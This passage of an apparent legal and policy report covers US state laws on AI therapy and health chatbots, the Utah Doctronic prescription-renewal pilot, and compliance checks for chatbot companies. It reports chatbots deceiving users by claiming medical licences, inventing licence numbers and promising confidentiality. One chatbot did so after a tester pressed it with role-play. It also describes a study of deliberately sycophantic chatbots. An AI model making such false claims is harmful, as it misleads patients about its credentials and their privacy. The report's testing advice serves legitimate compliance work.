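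Rhode Island copied much of Illinois's wording but apparently not its fines. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026), in the version the Senate passed, attaches penalties only to breaches of confidentiality, so a company that offered AI therapy there would be breaking the law but might not be fined. Sources disagree on when the law takes effect. The Senate's text makes it effective on passage, which Moen dates to 22 June, while Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) gives 1 January 2027.

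Tennessee's law forbids developers and deployers to advertise or represent that an AI system "is or is able to act as a qualified mental ..." (quoted in LexBlog, 2026). It does not ban AI therapy, so a chatbot could treat someone's depression for months without its maker breaking that rule, as long as nobody made that claim.

Colorado's law also stops short of a ban. The original bill would have made it unlawful for anyone to offer psychotherapy unless a regulated professional provided it, but legislators removed that provision. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), the final law mostly restricts therapists. They can let an AI system talk therapeutically with a client only if they take part in real time.

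For other companies, Colorado's law mainly restricts what they may claim. They may not say that their AI provides psychotherapy or suggest that its users have the confidentiality of a therapist's client. Becker's Behavioral Health says the law "prohibits AI therapy chatbots", and the Colorado House Democrats say it makes sure that a licensed professional delivers psychotherapy. Both descriptions fit the original bill better than the law that passed.

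Four of the seven states (Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont) ban AI therapy without a professional, Nevada bans AI systems built for therapy, and Tennessee and Colorado mostly restrict what companies say. Other counts differ because they use different categories. Moen counts six states, including Utah but not Maine or Colorado.

Some of the 2026 laws also defer to federal regulators. Rhode Island exempts AI tools that the FDA has cleared, and Maine exempts AI that federal health authorities have authorised. Vermont lets professionals prescribe or recommend FDA-authorised software, provided they review and approve the services. These provisions will have little effect until the FDA authorises generative AI devices, but they support Becker's view that states are filling a gap, because their drafters expected federal review to matter once it exists.

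### Pennsylvania's own bills

Pennsylvania's Senate passed a companion-chatbot bill almost unanimously in March, but the bill had not become law by 1 September, when Tobey and colleagues listed the states with such laws. The delay makes the administration's decision to sue under the old Medical Practice Act easier to understand.

On 5 May, a Pennsylvania House committee voted 19–7 for House Bill 1925 (Downard, 2026, *Pennsylvania sues AI chatbot as state lawmakers wrestle with stricter regulations*). The bill would make health providers and insurers disclose their use of AI and leave substantive clinical and coverage decisions to humans. Its sponsor, Arvind Venkat, a practising physician, said that legislators were "flying blind" because they did not know when AI was in use. Hospitals and insurers opposed the bill. Eric Nelson, a Republican member, worried that a Pennsylvania-only rule could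 hold back a fast-changing technology.

House Bill 1925 is aimed at hospitals and insurers, so it would do little about a role-play platform. The same committee also advanced House Bill 95 with only Democratic votes. That bill would require disclosure of AI-generated content. A similar proposal passed the House 146–54 last year but never got a hearing in the Senate.

### The federal order against state AI laws

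On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. Cooley describes the order's three main tools: lawsuits by an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, a Commerce Department review of "onerous" state laws, and a White House proposal for a federal statute that would override conflicting state laws. The task force can argue, for example, that a state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce or conflicts with federal rules.

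The order did not cancel any state law. Downard describes it as an order to override state laws, but a president cannot do that alone. Only the Constitution, an act of Congress or a rule that an agency makes with power from Congress can override a state law. Companies still have to obey AB 489 and the other state laws until a court or Congress acts.

The order also threatens some of these laws more than others. It directs the Commerce Department to look for laws that make AI models alter their truthful outputs. Illinois's law is an easier target than AB 489, because the Illinois law can keep a chatbot from giving accurate and useful help, while AB 489 stops a system from making a false claim. The order also says the White House proposal should leave child-safety laws alone, which would help many of the companion-chatbot laws, though perhaps not their rules for adults.

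Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. By May 2026, Downard reported, members of both parties were backing a bill to ban AI companions for minors. It would also require chatbots to tell every user, at regular intervals, that they are not human and have no professional credentials. The bill would address Emilie's false licence more directly than most state laws do. As of late October, Moen wrote, no federal statute covered AI therapy.

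A company can also challenge a state law without waiting for the task force. xAI sued over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination before the state repealed parts of it. The suit was probably not the only cause, since Colorado had been reconsidering the law for some time. But a lawsuit and a legislature's own doubts can lead to the repeal of an AI-specific statute before any appeals court has ruled on it.

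### Whether old laws are harder to attack

Tech Brew argues that a federal framework might struggle to displace ordinary licensing rules, which is convincing as a prediction about Congress. The moratorium the House passed in 2025 would have spared generally applicable laws that treated AI systems like comparable systems, and few members of Congress would want to be accused of stopping states from licensing doctors. Licensing laws are also less likely to be pre-empted by federal medical device law.

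The advantage is smaller in court, where either kind of law would be hard to challenge on interstate commerce grounds. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. If a state can ban pork because of how farmers in other states raised the pigs, it has a good argument for regulating what an out-of-state chatbot tells the state's residents.

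An old licensing law may even be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a law written for AI. Texas lost to the vet Ronald Hines because an ordinary licensing rule, unrelated to AI, restricted his advice. AB 489 was written for AI, but it restricts only misleading claims about credentials, which states have more freedom to forbid. If Pennsylvania's board used the Medical Practice Act's broad definition of medicine to stop a chatbot from giving correct advice, the Act's age would not protect it from a First Amendment challenge.

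Many of the new statutes also borrow from older ones. Becker's Behavioral Health reports that the therapy laws rely largely on states' authority to license mental health professionals, and AB 489 mostly extends existing title rules to new defendants. If Congress barred state "AI regulation", it would have to specify whether the ban covers these hybrid laws, and companies and states would argue about the answer for years.

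A state can use both kinds of law. If Congress overrode AB 489, California would still have its older title rules, and the state's lawyers could argue, as Pennsylvania's do, that a chatbot's false claim counts as a claim by the company that runs it. The company would probably respond by quoting the legislature's lawyers, who wrote in 2025 that applying those rules to AI expanded them.

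## Utah's trial of an AI that renews prescriptions

Utah has used its licensing power for nearly the opposite purpose from Pennsylvania. In January 2026, it announced that an AI system made by Doctronic, a health start-up, could renew prescriptions. Becker treated the trial as an exception to the states' strict approach. The exception is large because Doctronic's system can send a drug order to a pharmacy, whereas Emilie only offered an assessment.

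### How Utah waives its own rules

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can sign a *regulatory mitigation agreement*, which temporarily waives some state rules so that the state can test an AI product and report to the legislature. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, the office had made such agreements with ElizaChat and with Dentacor, whose AI helps diagnose dental conditions, before it made one with Doctronic. Zach Boyd, the office's director, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the office accepts a product that current law may forbid, as long as the legislature probably never meant to block it.

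The parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. It lets the system authorise renewals without giving it a medical licence, and the state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to take enforcement action over those renewals if Doctronic keeps to the terms. The division makes a similar promise to any clinician who is the named prescriber on a renewal but has no contact with the patient. A renewal could therefore carry a doctor's name even if no doctor had looked at it.

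The waiver covers nothing else that Doctronic does, and the office can end it at any time. Patients can still sue if the system harms them. Federal law still applies, and Doctronic must obtain any federal permits it needs.

### From pill bottle to pharmacy

Suppose a man in rural Utah has taken sertraline for a year and has no refills left. He opens a free account, and an outside company verifies his identity. Doctronic must tell him that he is dealing with AI, which Utah's disclosure law also requires, and must explain how to complain to the state. He uploads a photograph of his pill bottle or an old label. The system checks that the name on it matches his identity and checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network with records of dispensed drugs.

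The system asks the patient why he takes the drug, whether it works and whether he has had side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests he should have had. If his answers fit the clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot change his dose or start him on a new drug.

A doctor licensed in Utah takes over if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if other information conflicts, or if the case looks complicated. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI system, can also refer it to a doctor.

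The list of about 190 drugs includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives. It excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics. *Utah becomes first state to pilot AI for prescription renewals* reports that each renewal costs $4 and that insurance may cover it later. A video visit with a doctor through Doctronic costs $39.

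Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice insurance policy for AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Yet its terms of service said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed in May that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause and stop applying the cap to renewals. The office was right to object, because malpractice insurance does little for patients who have waived the right to claim on it.

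The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
- After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Fierce Healthcare instead describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases. If the parties have agreed to that change, it removes much of the protection in the phase when the system first acts alone.

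### The evidence before launch

Doctronic's main evidence was its own study of 500 telehealth urgent-care visits, which compared the system with board-certified clinicians. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged the system better in 36.1% of cases. The company also reported no clinical hallucinations. The results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

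Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported for the Associated Press that both of Doctronic's founders were among the study's authors and that nobody independent had reviewed it. The study also tested urgent care, which is a different task from renewing prescriptions. An urgent-care clinician diagnoses someone who has just fallen ill, whereas a renewal depends on whether a drug that once suited the patient still does. The study measured agreement with clinicians and did not follow patients to see how they fared. Its 500 visits were also too few to rule out rare errors. A system that made a serious mistake once in every 200 visits on average would still have about an 8% chance of getting through 500 without one.

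Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. That seems right, since Doctronic could have tested the system on old renewal requests. But the first phase collects the missing data fairly safely, as long as the doctors' reviews are careful.

### Results from the first five months

About three months into the trial, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the trial was benefiting patients.

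In May the state published results for the trial's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They thought 31% of the referrals were overly cautious.

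A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate. This way of counting favors the system, because the second review could only raise the percentage. Apparently no second doctor checked the renewals that the first had approved.

The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on information the system had gathered. If the system missed that a patient had become pregnant, the doctor might miss it too. The state has begun an independent review, but Fierce Healthcare reported no results from it in August.

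Utah set a stricter standard for its next renewal trial, in which Legion Health renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. To meet the Utah Department of Commerce's requirements, Legion needs doctors to agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement with the state provides for tracking the same kind of rate but sets no minimum. If the state measures doctors' agreement the same way for both companies, Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both fall short of Legion's first threshold.

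### The licensing board asks for a suspension

Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told Perrone that he and his colleagues learned of the trial from the news. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter that strongly recommended suspending the trial immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without one may stay on unsuitable drugs for months or years. Smith gave the example of blood thinners, which were on Doctronic's list and become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

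The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that several medical professionals had vetted the trial, that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, and that the office could cancel the agreement if the system proved unsafe. They offered to share data with the board but said its role was advisory. They also complained that the members should have acted through a public meeting. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company was following "the process as designed", according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026).

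The promise that a doctor reviews every renewal is a good answer only for the first phase, which the trial is meant to move beyond. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) supported the board's call for suspension, while the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI, told Perrone that such resistance mainly reflects economic fears. Doctors do have an income to protect, but that doesn't make Smith's point about blood thinners less valid.

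The office conceded much of the medical argument in its memorandum of 6 May. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received but does not reliably show test results or a new diagnosis. The office accepted that such gaps matter most in chronic disease, which the trial covers. In the trial's defence, the office noted that Utah pharmacists may already give some emergency refills without a prescriber's approval, and that telehealth doctors often lack a patient's full records. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so strictly requiring full records could exclude people the trial is meant to help.

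The office therefore recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, but let them decline both. It also proposed tighter rules for particular drugs:

- Doctronic would remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats.
- Patients on blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor at around 90 days.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a recent blood test on file.

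The same memorandum says that Doctronic's list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This seems inconsistent with its request for current laboratory results for blood thinners and chlorthalidone. The apparent inconsistency supports the board's complaint that the state should have consulted it before the launch.

The board failed to get the trial suspended, but the trial has changed. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide deck that Boyd's office prepared for the board, lists the removal of one drug, clearer liability terms, better continuity of care and outside checks on the data. The office and the board have also set up a joint working group.

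Utah's medical board can only advise, whereas Pennsylvania's is the plaintiff in the lawsuit against Character.AI. The division that enforces Utah's licensing law signed the agreement with Doctronic before the board knew about it. A state can therefore use its licensing power to allow an AI system over the objections of the doctors on its licensing board.

### More trials, and an unclear end to the first

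In April the state assured the board that Doctronic's system was "strictly prohibited" from starting new prescriptions. Less than six months later, it had allowed another company's AI to start them. Nolla Health's app prescribes topical acne treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily.

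Acne creams are much less dangerous than blood thinners, and Nolla says it worked with the medical board before launching. But the approval fits a warning from Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, that accepting one use of AI in health care quickly leads to far more than anyone first intended. Mello now sits on the state's health AI advisory group. Utah approved two other trials around the same time, and the office's undated slides mention about 40 new proposals.

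In August, Doctronic's trial was still in its first phase, so its system had not yet sent a renewal to a pharmacy without a doctor's approval. Either the system had treated fewer than 250 patients in seven months or the state was not ready to let it move to the next phase. The agreement's 12-month term would have ended around 24 October unless the state granted the single extension it allows. It is not publicly clear whether the state did, so the trial's status in December is uncertain.

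### The federal permission that Utah cannot give

Doctronic's executives consider the system part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell Perrone whether they had asked the FDA for permission. An FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central, but did not say whether Doctronic needs authorisation.

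Doctronic's system probably counts as a medical device under federal law, at least in the later phases. Software that decides whether a patient should continue a drug has an obvious medical purpose, whereas ChatGPT benefits from doubt about its intended use. In the first phase, Doctronic could argue that the system only advises a doctor, as exempt decision support software does, although the system also questions the patient directly. That argument fails once prescriptions go out before any doctor has seen them. As Robertson pointed out, a product can practise medicine under state law and still be a device under federal law.

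Sara Gerke, the Illinois law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology in a discussion of Nolla that state waivers cannot lift federal requirements. The same is true of Doctronic's waiver. Gerke also asked whether an AI tool may prescribe at all. Under 21 U.S.C. 353(b), a pharmacist generally needs a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law" to dispense a prescription drug. Putting a human prescriber's name on each renewal may help Doctronic meet that rule, but a court might not accept the name of a doctor who never saw the request.

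The FDA's inaction leaves Utah free to run these trials and other states free to restrict chatbots. Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services outright. Bressman also favours licensing, but only for systems that first meet common standards. Utah's office has listed a similar long-term idea, in which the FDA would evaluate an AI system's training and the state would then supervise the system through a "digital residency".

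## What the cases mean for companies that deploy chatbots

A company that offers a chatbot to the public may have to answer to a medical board, an attorney general, the FDA or a patient's lawyer. Each would look for different evidence, but much of it would come from the company's own advertisements, test results and chat logs, which the company can review before any of them asks.

Law firms' advice to clients on how to prepare differs mainly in emphasis. Troutman Pepper Locke concentrates on design. It advises health IT companies to build tools that "do not function as, or appear to be, licensed clinicians", and to keep track of state enforcement and of the portals where people report chatbots. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026) has more on business relationships. The firm expects AI vendors and their customers to dispute who pays when something goes wrong, and customers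 to demand the right to audit what they buy. The most important warning for hospitals comes from Duane Morris, which gives almost no instructions but says a chatbot that seems to practise medicine can create enforcement risk for the institution that deploys it as well as for the vendor.

Troutman Pepper Locke's advice is the easiest to act on. Alston & Bird has the fullest list of what regulators may examine, from avatars to invented employment histories. None of the three firms puts the work in order, but the lawsuits and statutes so far suggest seven checks:

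| What to check | Who could act | What they would look for |
|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot can be made to say about its credentials | Licensing boards | Character names and profiles, transcripts, licence numbers that match no record |
| Whether it diagnoses or treats individuals | Licensing boards, state health departments, injured patients | Long conversations, recommended doses, medical records |
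| Whether the marketing matches the performance | Attorneys general, the FTC | Advertisements, test results, internal messages |
| Whether its intended use makes it a medical device | The FDA | Marketing claims, design, sales to clinics |
| Which state laws apply | The agency each statute names | Users' locations, the disclosures they saw, dates |
| How the contract divides responsibility | Any of these authorities, or the other company | The contract, and records of who wrote the instructions and approved changes |
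| How the company handles complaints | Any of these authorities | Complaint logs, dates of fixes, repeat tests |

### Ask the chatbot for its licence

The test that White ran for Spotlight PA in June is a good model for the first check, because anyone can repeat it from outside the company. On ten popular companion and role-play chatbots, White chose or created a doctor character where possible, listed some symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Five of the ten gave a false Pennsylvania licence number when asked. A ready-made Talkie character called "Dr. Jenna", which had more than 37,000 "connectors", said the symptoms could come from depression and gave its licence number as "12345". ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed when tested the same way.

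Companies can't rely on a single question to test whether a chatbot will pose as a doctor. Replika's chatbot would have passed such a test, because when asked whether it was a doctor, it said it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. But after White told the chatbot it was a doctor, it supplied a false licence number on request.

The tester should therefore press the chatbot by telling it that it is a doctor, asking again after a long conversation, and saying that the role-play is over and the question is serious. The tester should also try other professions and other states. Each test should be repeated many times, because the same model can answer the same question differently and a medical board may need only one transcript to act. If a chatbot claims a licence in one conversation out of 100, a tester who runs 100 conversations has about a 37% chance of never seeing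 it. With 300 conversations, the chance falls to about 5%. White's article does not give the number of attempts on each platform, so the results show that the false claims were easy to get but not how common they are.

The tester should also write down other false promises, such as confidentiality. In April 2025 a reporter for 404 Media asked a chatbot on Meta's AI Studio whether it was a licensed therapist. It said that it was a licensed psychologist and that everything they discussed was "completely confidential". The Consumer Federation of America (2025) found similar promises and compared them with the terms of service, which let Character.AI and Meta use what people typed for purposes such as product development and marketing. A licensing board would want the record of the chatbot's claim to be licensed, and an attorney general could use both that claim and the promise of confidentiality.

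Kindroid told White that when a character is set up as a physician and a user asks for a licence number, the model produces plausible-sounding output to match the role, just as it would invent a case citation. It added that the model cannot consult the medical board's registry. This explains the behaviour well but is a poor defence, because a model that cannot look up a real number does not have to give a false one. The explanation also makes it harder for Kindroid to say later that the behaviour surprised it.

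Replika replied that it "is not a medical triage service and has never offered itself as one". That defence would help more with the FDA, which looks at intended use, than with a medical board, which could ask why the character had a licence number. Replika also said it had "taken measures" to address valid concerns raised by Pennsylvania's lawsuit, but didn't describe them. The other three companies did not answer White's questions about safeguards.

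### Find where information becomes advice

Most licensing laws define medicine too broadly to help an engineer tell which conversations count as practicing it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which binds companies that build on its Claude models, is more practical. Under the policy, medical recommendations include diagnosing a condition, recommending or changing a treatment or dose, and interpreting a person's symptoms or test results for triage. Explaining how a condition or treatment works does not count unless the model applies the explanation to the individual.

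A company could use this distinction to sort a sample of its real conversations, whichever model it uses. The distinction has no legal force, and a board could take a stricter view. But it would be important for a company to learn that its "information service" named doses in a tenth of those conversations.

The sample should include long conversations. The Florida pastor who sued OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT's warnings faded over many months, and Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* adds that the advice he describes often came with spiritual guidance. Asking 500 separate medical questions would not reveal either problem.

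### A defence against one regulator can help another

A company needs to test exactly what its advertisements claim. Jennifer Kraschnewski, the Penn State physician, co-authored a study in May in which doctors judged common language models' diagnoses accurate about 76% of the time. She told White that this error rate was more than double an average physician's. A company whose chatbot performed like that could not fairly promise "a doctor's answer". A company advertising a better result would need to explain it as Texas required Pieces to, including what it counted as an error.

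A product's name is also a claim about the product. Athni points out that Doctronic markets its system as an AI doctor but says in its disclaimers that it is not licensed and does not practise medicine or give medical advice. Patients will probably remember the name better than the disclaimers, and an attorney general could point to the contrast between them.

Companies should also be careful how they defend such claims. Good evidence that a chatbot diagnoses accurately would help against a charge of deception, but it could also help the FDA show that the chatbot is a medical device and a licensing board show that it practises medicine. If the company tells the FDA that its product is only for wellness, an attorney general may ask why the advertisement mentioned a doctor. One person should therefore read the advertisements, test reports and any letters to regulators together, because separate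 teams could easily contradict one another.

### Adopt the cheap state rules everywhere

A company with users in every state has little reason to follow each state's law on credentials separately, because it gives up almost nothing by keeping its chatbot from falsely claiming a health licence anywhere. California and several other states forbid AI systems to imply that they hold one, Oregon bars them from using nursing titles, and Pennsylvania is trying to get the same result from an old statute. Telling users that they are talking to AI also takes little effort, and Texas has a disclosure rule for AI in diagnosis and treatment.

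Following the same rule on credentials in every state would also prepare the company for the CHATBOT Act, which Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in Congress in March. According to Alston & Bird, the bill would forbid companies to imply that a chatbot holds a licence in health care, law, accounting and some other fields. The FTC could enforce it, and affected individuals could sue.

Limits on therapy, by contrast, give the company a reason to comply state by state, because obeying them everywhere would take a possibly useful service away from people in states that allow it. In Illinois, for instance, the company could block the therapy feature or have a licensed professional provide the therapy. It would need reasonably reliable information about where its users are, and a regulator would probably ask for that information first.

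### Whether disclaimers protect the company

McDermott tells clients that disclaimers "are not a safe harbor", because Pennsylvania sued Character.AI despite the company's disclaimers. The suit shows that disclaimers may not deter a regulator, but no court has decided how much they count in that case. Alston & Bird's warning is narrower and easier to support. The firm expects scrutiny of disclaimers that are too weak, buried, or contradicted by what the chatbot does.

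Disclaimers in terms of service are also weak against a medical board, because the board never agreed to them. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, the lawyer Brenda Leong argues that people have some responsibility to understand that a machine is not their doctor. Her argument is a fair response to some users who sue, but a weak one to Pennsylvania's board, which does not have to show that anyone was injured.

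The best recent experiment on whether users heed such labels dealt with personal conflicts, not medicine. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. Some saw no label, while others saw one of several banners throughout the chat. The simplest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human."

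The simple banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Stronger banners, which warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when the users were wrong, lowered trust by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. They did not reliably change how right people thought they were or whether they meant to repair the conflict, so people could apparently understand the warning and still be influenced by the flattery.

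Character.AI's label is stronger than the simple banner. According to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' policies, it includes the words "treat everything it says as fiction". Nobody seems to have tested that wording on people who ask for medical help, but the experiment gives reason to doubt that a banner alone has much effect.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short exchanges about medical problems such as chest pain and heartburn. The share who would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50% to 89% across exchanges with a disclaimer, and from about 41% to 88% across those without one. The similar ranges suggest that disclaimers had almost no effect, but the study cannot establish this because the medical advice also varied between exchanges. The 89% came from an exchange in which the chatbot told someone to ignore heartburn because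 it is "never dangerous". Most participants could see that this advice was bad and would probably have wanted a second opinion with or without the disclaimer.

More worryingly, when the study's chatbot gave inaccurate advice about a headache with visual disturbance, 36% of participants thought the advice was accurate. The exact figure is uncertain because no clinician had checked the researchers' labels of what was accurate, but a company should not rely on users to catch its mistakes.

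### How often models give warnings

Published figures on medical disclaimers appear to conflict. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions and found disclaimers in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model but 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) found that 97% of 908 answers from four models told the patient to consult a professional.

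Both results can be right, because the researchers counted different things. Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit disclaimers such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", while Reis and colleagues mainly measured advice to see a doctor. Models had largely stopped giving such disclaimers but still advised people to see a doctor.

The referral is probably more useful to a patient, since it suggests something to do, but the lost statement matters more to a company worried about holding out. Sharma and colleagues also found that the drop was especially large for mental health, where the 2022 model had included a disclaimer in 80.7% of answers. By 2025, two of the four models they tested gave no disclaimers in response to any medical question.

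Newer models may have reversed part of the decline in disclaimers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions about low back pain, but in only 28% of answers about images. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included them in every text answer and no image answers. The study had only 50 image answers, so the image percentages are rough. A company whose users upload scans or photographs should test separately whether answers about them include disclaimers.

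There is only poor evidence that a warning means the answer is more likely to be wrong, though it would help if it did. Reis and colleagues found stronger referrals for more urgent symptoms, which is sensible. However, *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, which covered only ten fictional eye cases, found almost no correlation between DeepSeek R1's disclaimers and potentially harmful answers. These findings suggest that models are better at detecting serious symptoms than their own mistakes.

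### What companies have changed in their policies

In October 2025 OpenAI changed its usage policies to prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". OpenAI told CTV News that this was "not a new change" and that ChatGPT would continue to help people understand health information, after some people took the revision to mean that it would stop discussing health. The law firm Baker Donelson also expected the tools to work as before and saw the revision as essentially an attempt to limit liability.

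The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November and is aimed more clearly at other companies. Customers may not build or offer tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also may not state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials. A role-play platform that ran on an OpenAI model could lose access to the model if its doctor characters claimed licences, before any medical board sued.

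OpenAI also requires human review before its models automate high-stakes medical actions. A system that prescribed without a doctor, as Utah's trial is eventually meant to, would apparently need an exception, which OpenAI can grant case by case. These rules apply to OpenAI's customers, but ChatGPT itself still answers people's questions about their own symptoms, a service that customers could not freely copy using OpenAI's models.

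Anthropic's policy is more specific. A qualified person, licensed where the law requires it, must meaningfully review a medical recommendation before it reaches anyone who might rely on it, and the recipient must be told that AI helped produce it. ConductAtlas dates this version to 12 November. In 2025, Anthropic had limited its high-risk requirements to consumer-facing uses. The current policy applies when a recommendation affects an individual, so it also covers some decisions the model makes out of that person's sight.

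Character.AI has mostly changed the rules for its users. In October 2025, it announced that it would bar under-18s from chatting with its characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Its community guidelines also prohibit users from giving or seeking medical advice (ConductAtlas, *Professional Advice Prohibition*). Neither rule prevents the model from giving an adult user an invented licence number.

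These policies are contracts, so a medical board cannot enforce them, but they can matter in court. A company that agreed in writing not to let its chatbot claim credentials would struggle to argue that it had never thought about the risk.

### Contracts and complaints

A contract between a developer and a deployer can settle which of them pays, but it doesn't limit whom a regulator can pursue. Pennsylvania's board, for example, could seek an injunction against a hospital whatever its vendor had promised. An *indemnity*, a promise to cover another company's losses, protects a hospital only to the extent that the vendor can pay, so a hospital that buys from a start-up should ask about the start-up's insurance.

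The contract should therefore deal with control as well as money. The developer and the deployer need each other's information, because the developer knows when the model changes, while the deployer usually sees the advertisements and hears from patients. A deployer should at least get notice before a model update, the right to run its own tests, access to the chat logs and a way to switch the product off. The contract should name who will respond if an attorney general demands documents.

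Complaints deserve more attention than companies give them. Because Pennsylvania has a reporting form, a regulator may hear about a chatbot's false claim to hold a licence before the company does. Complaints sent to the company can also affect its legal position. Under Nevada's "knowingly" test, for example, a platform would find it harder to claim it did not know about a character after a user had sent it a screenshot.

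The company should try to reproduce the problem the same day, fix the model's behaviour as well as the character, test similar characters, and record what it did. Deleting one character while similar ones still claim to hold licences would look like evidence that the company understood the problem and made only the easiest fix.

### A role-play platform

A platform might host thousands of doctor and therapist characters created by users, advertise itself as entertainment and have no medical features. The marketing and device checks would raise little concern, but it would probably fail the credentials check. The platform can keep these characters, since a hospital drama harms nobody, and make the model leave the role when a user asks whether a licence is real. It can also block licence numbers offered as proof.

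The financial exposure depends heavily on how a court counts. Suppose the logs show 400 conversations in which a character told a user in Tennessee that it was a licensed therapist. At Tennessee's $5,000 per violation:

- One violation per conversation gives 400 × $5,000 = $2 million.
- If each conversation contains three false statements and each one counts, the total is 1,200 × $5,000 = $6 million.
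- If the court treats the whole failure as one violation, the total is $5,000.

The platform would first argue that it made no representations itself, because users wrote the characters. Private lawsuits and legal fees would add to its costs. Pennsylvania's board, by contrast, is not asking for money, but complying with an order that covers thousands of characters could cost more than the $2 million.

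### A general assistant

General assistants did well in White's test, so for the credentials check, companies mostly need to make sure that updates don't change that. The check for individual advice is harder to pass because these assistants plainly give it. A company that offers a general assistant cannot remove this risk by adding a sentence to its terms.

A company that deploys a chatbot can reduce the risk in the conversations that seem most dangerous. The pastor's allegations suggest testing whether the assistant still recommends urgent care on the two-hundredth message, after it has offered a diagnosis and the user has come to trust it. Sharma and colleagues proposed studying whether a model's memory of earlier conversations leads to fewer safety messages. The company can study this much more easily than outside researchers because it has the long conversations.

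Companies can control their marketing most easily, and it matters to both the FDA and attorneys general such as Florida's. A company may decide that a health section is worth the added legal risk, but it should then test the section as a health product.

### A hospital's symptom checker

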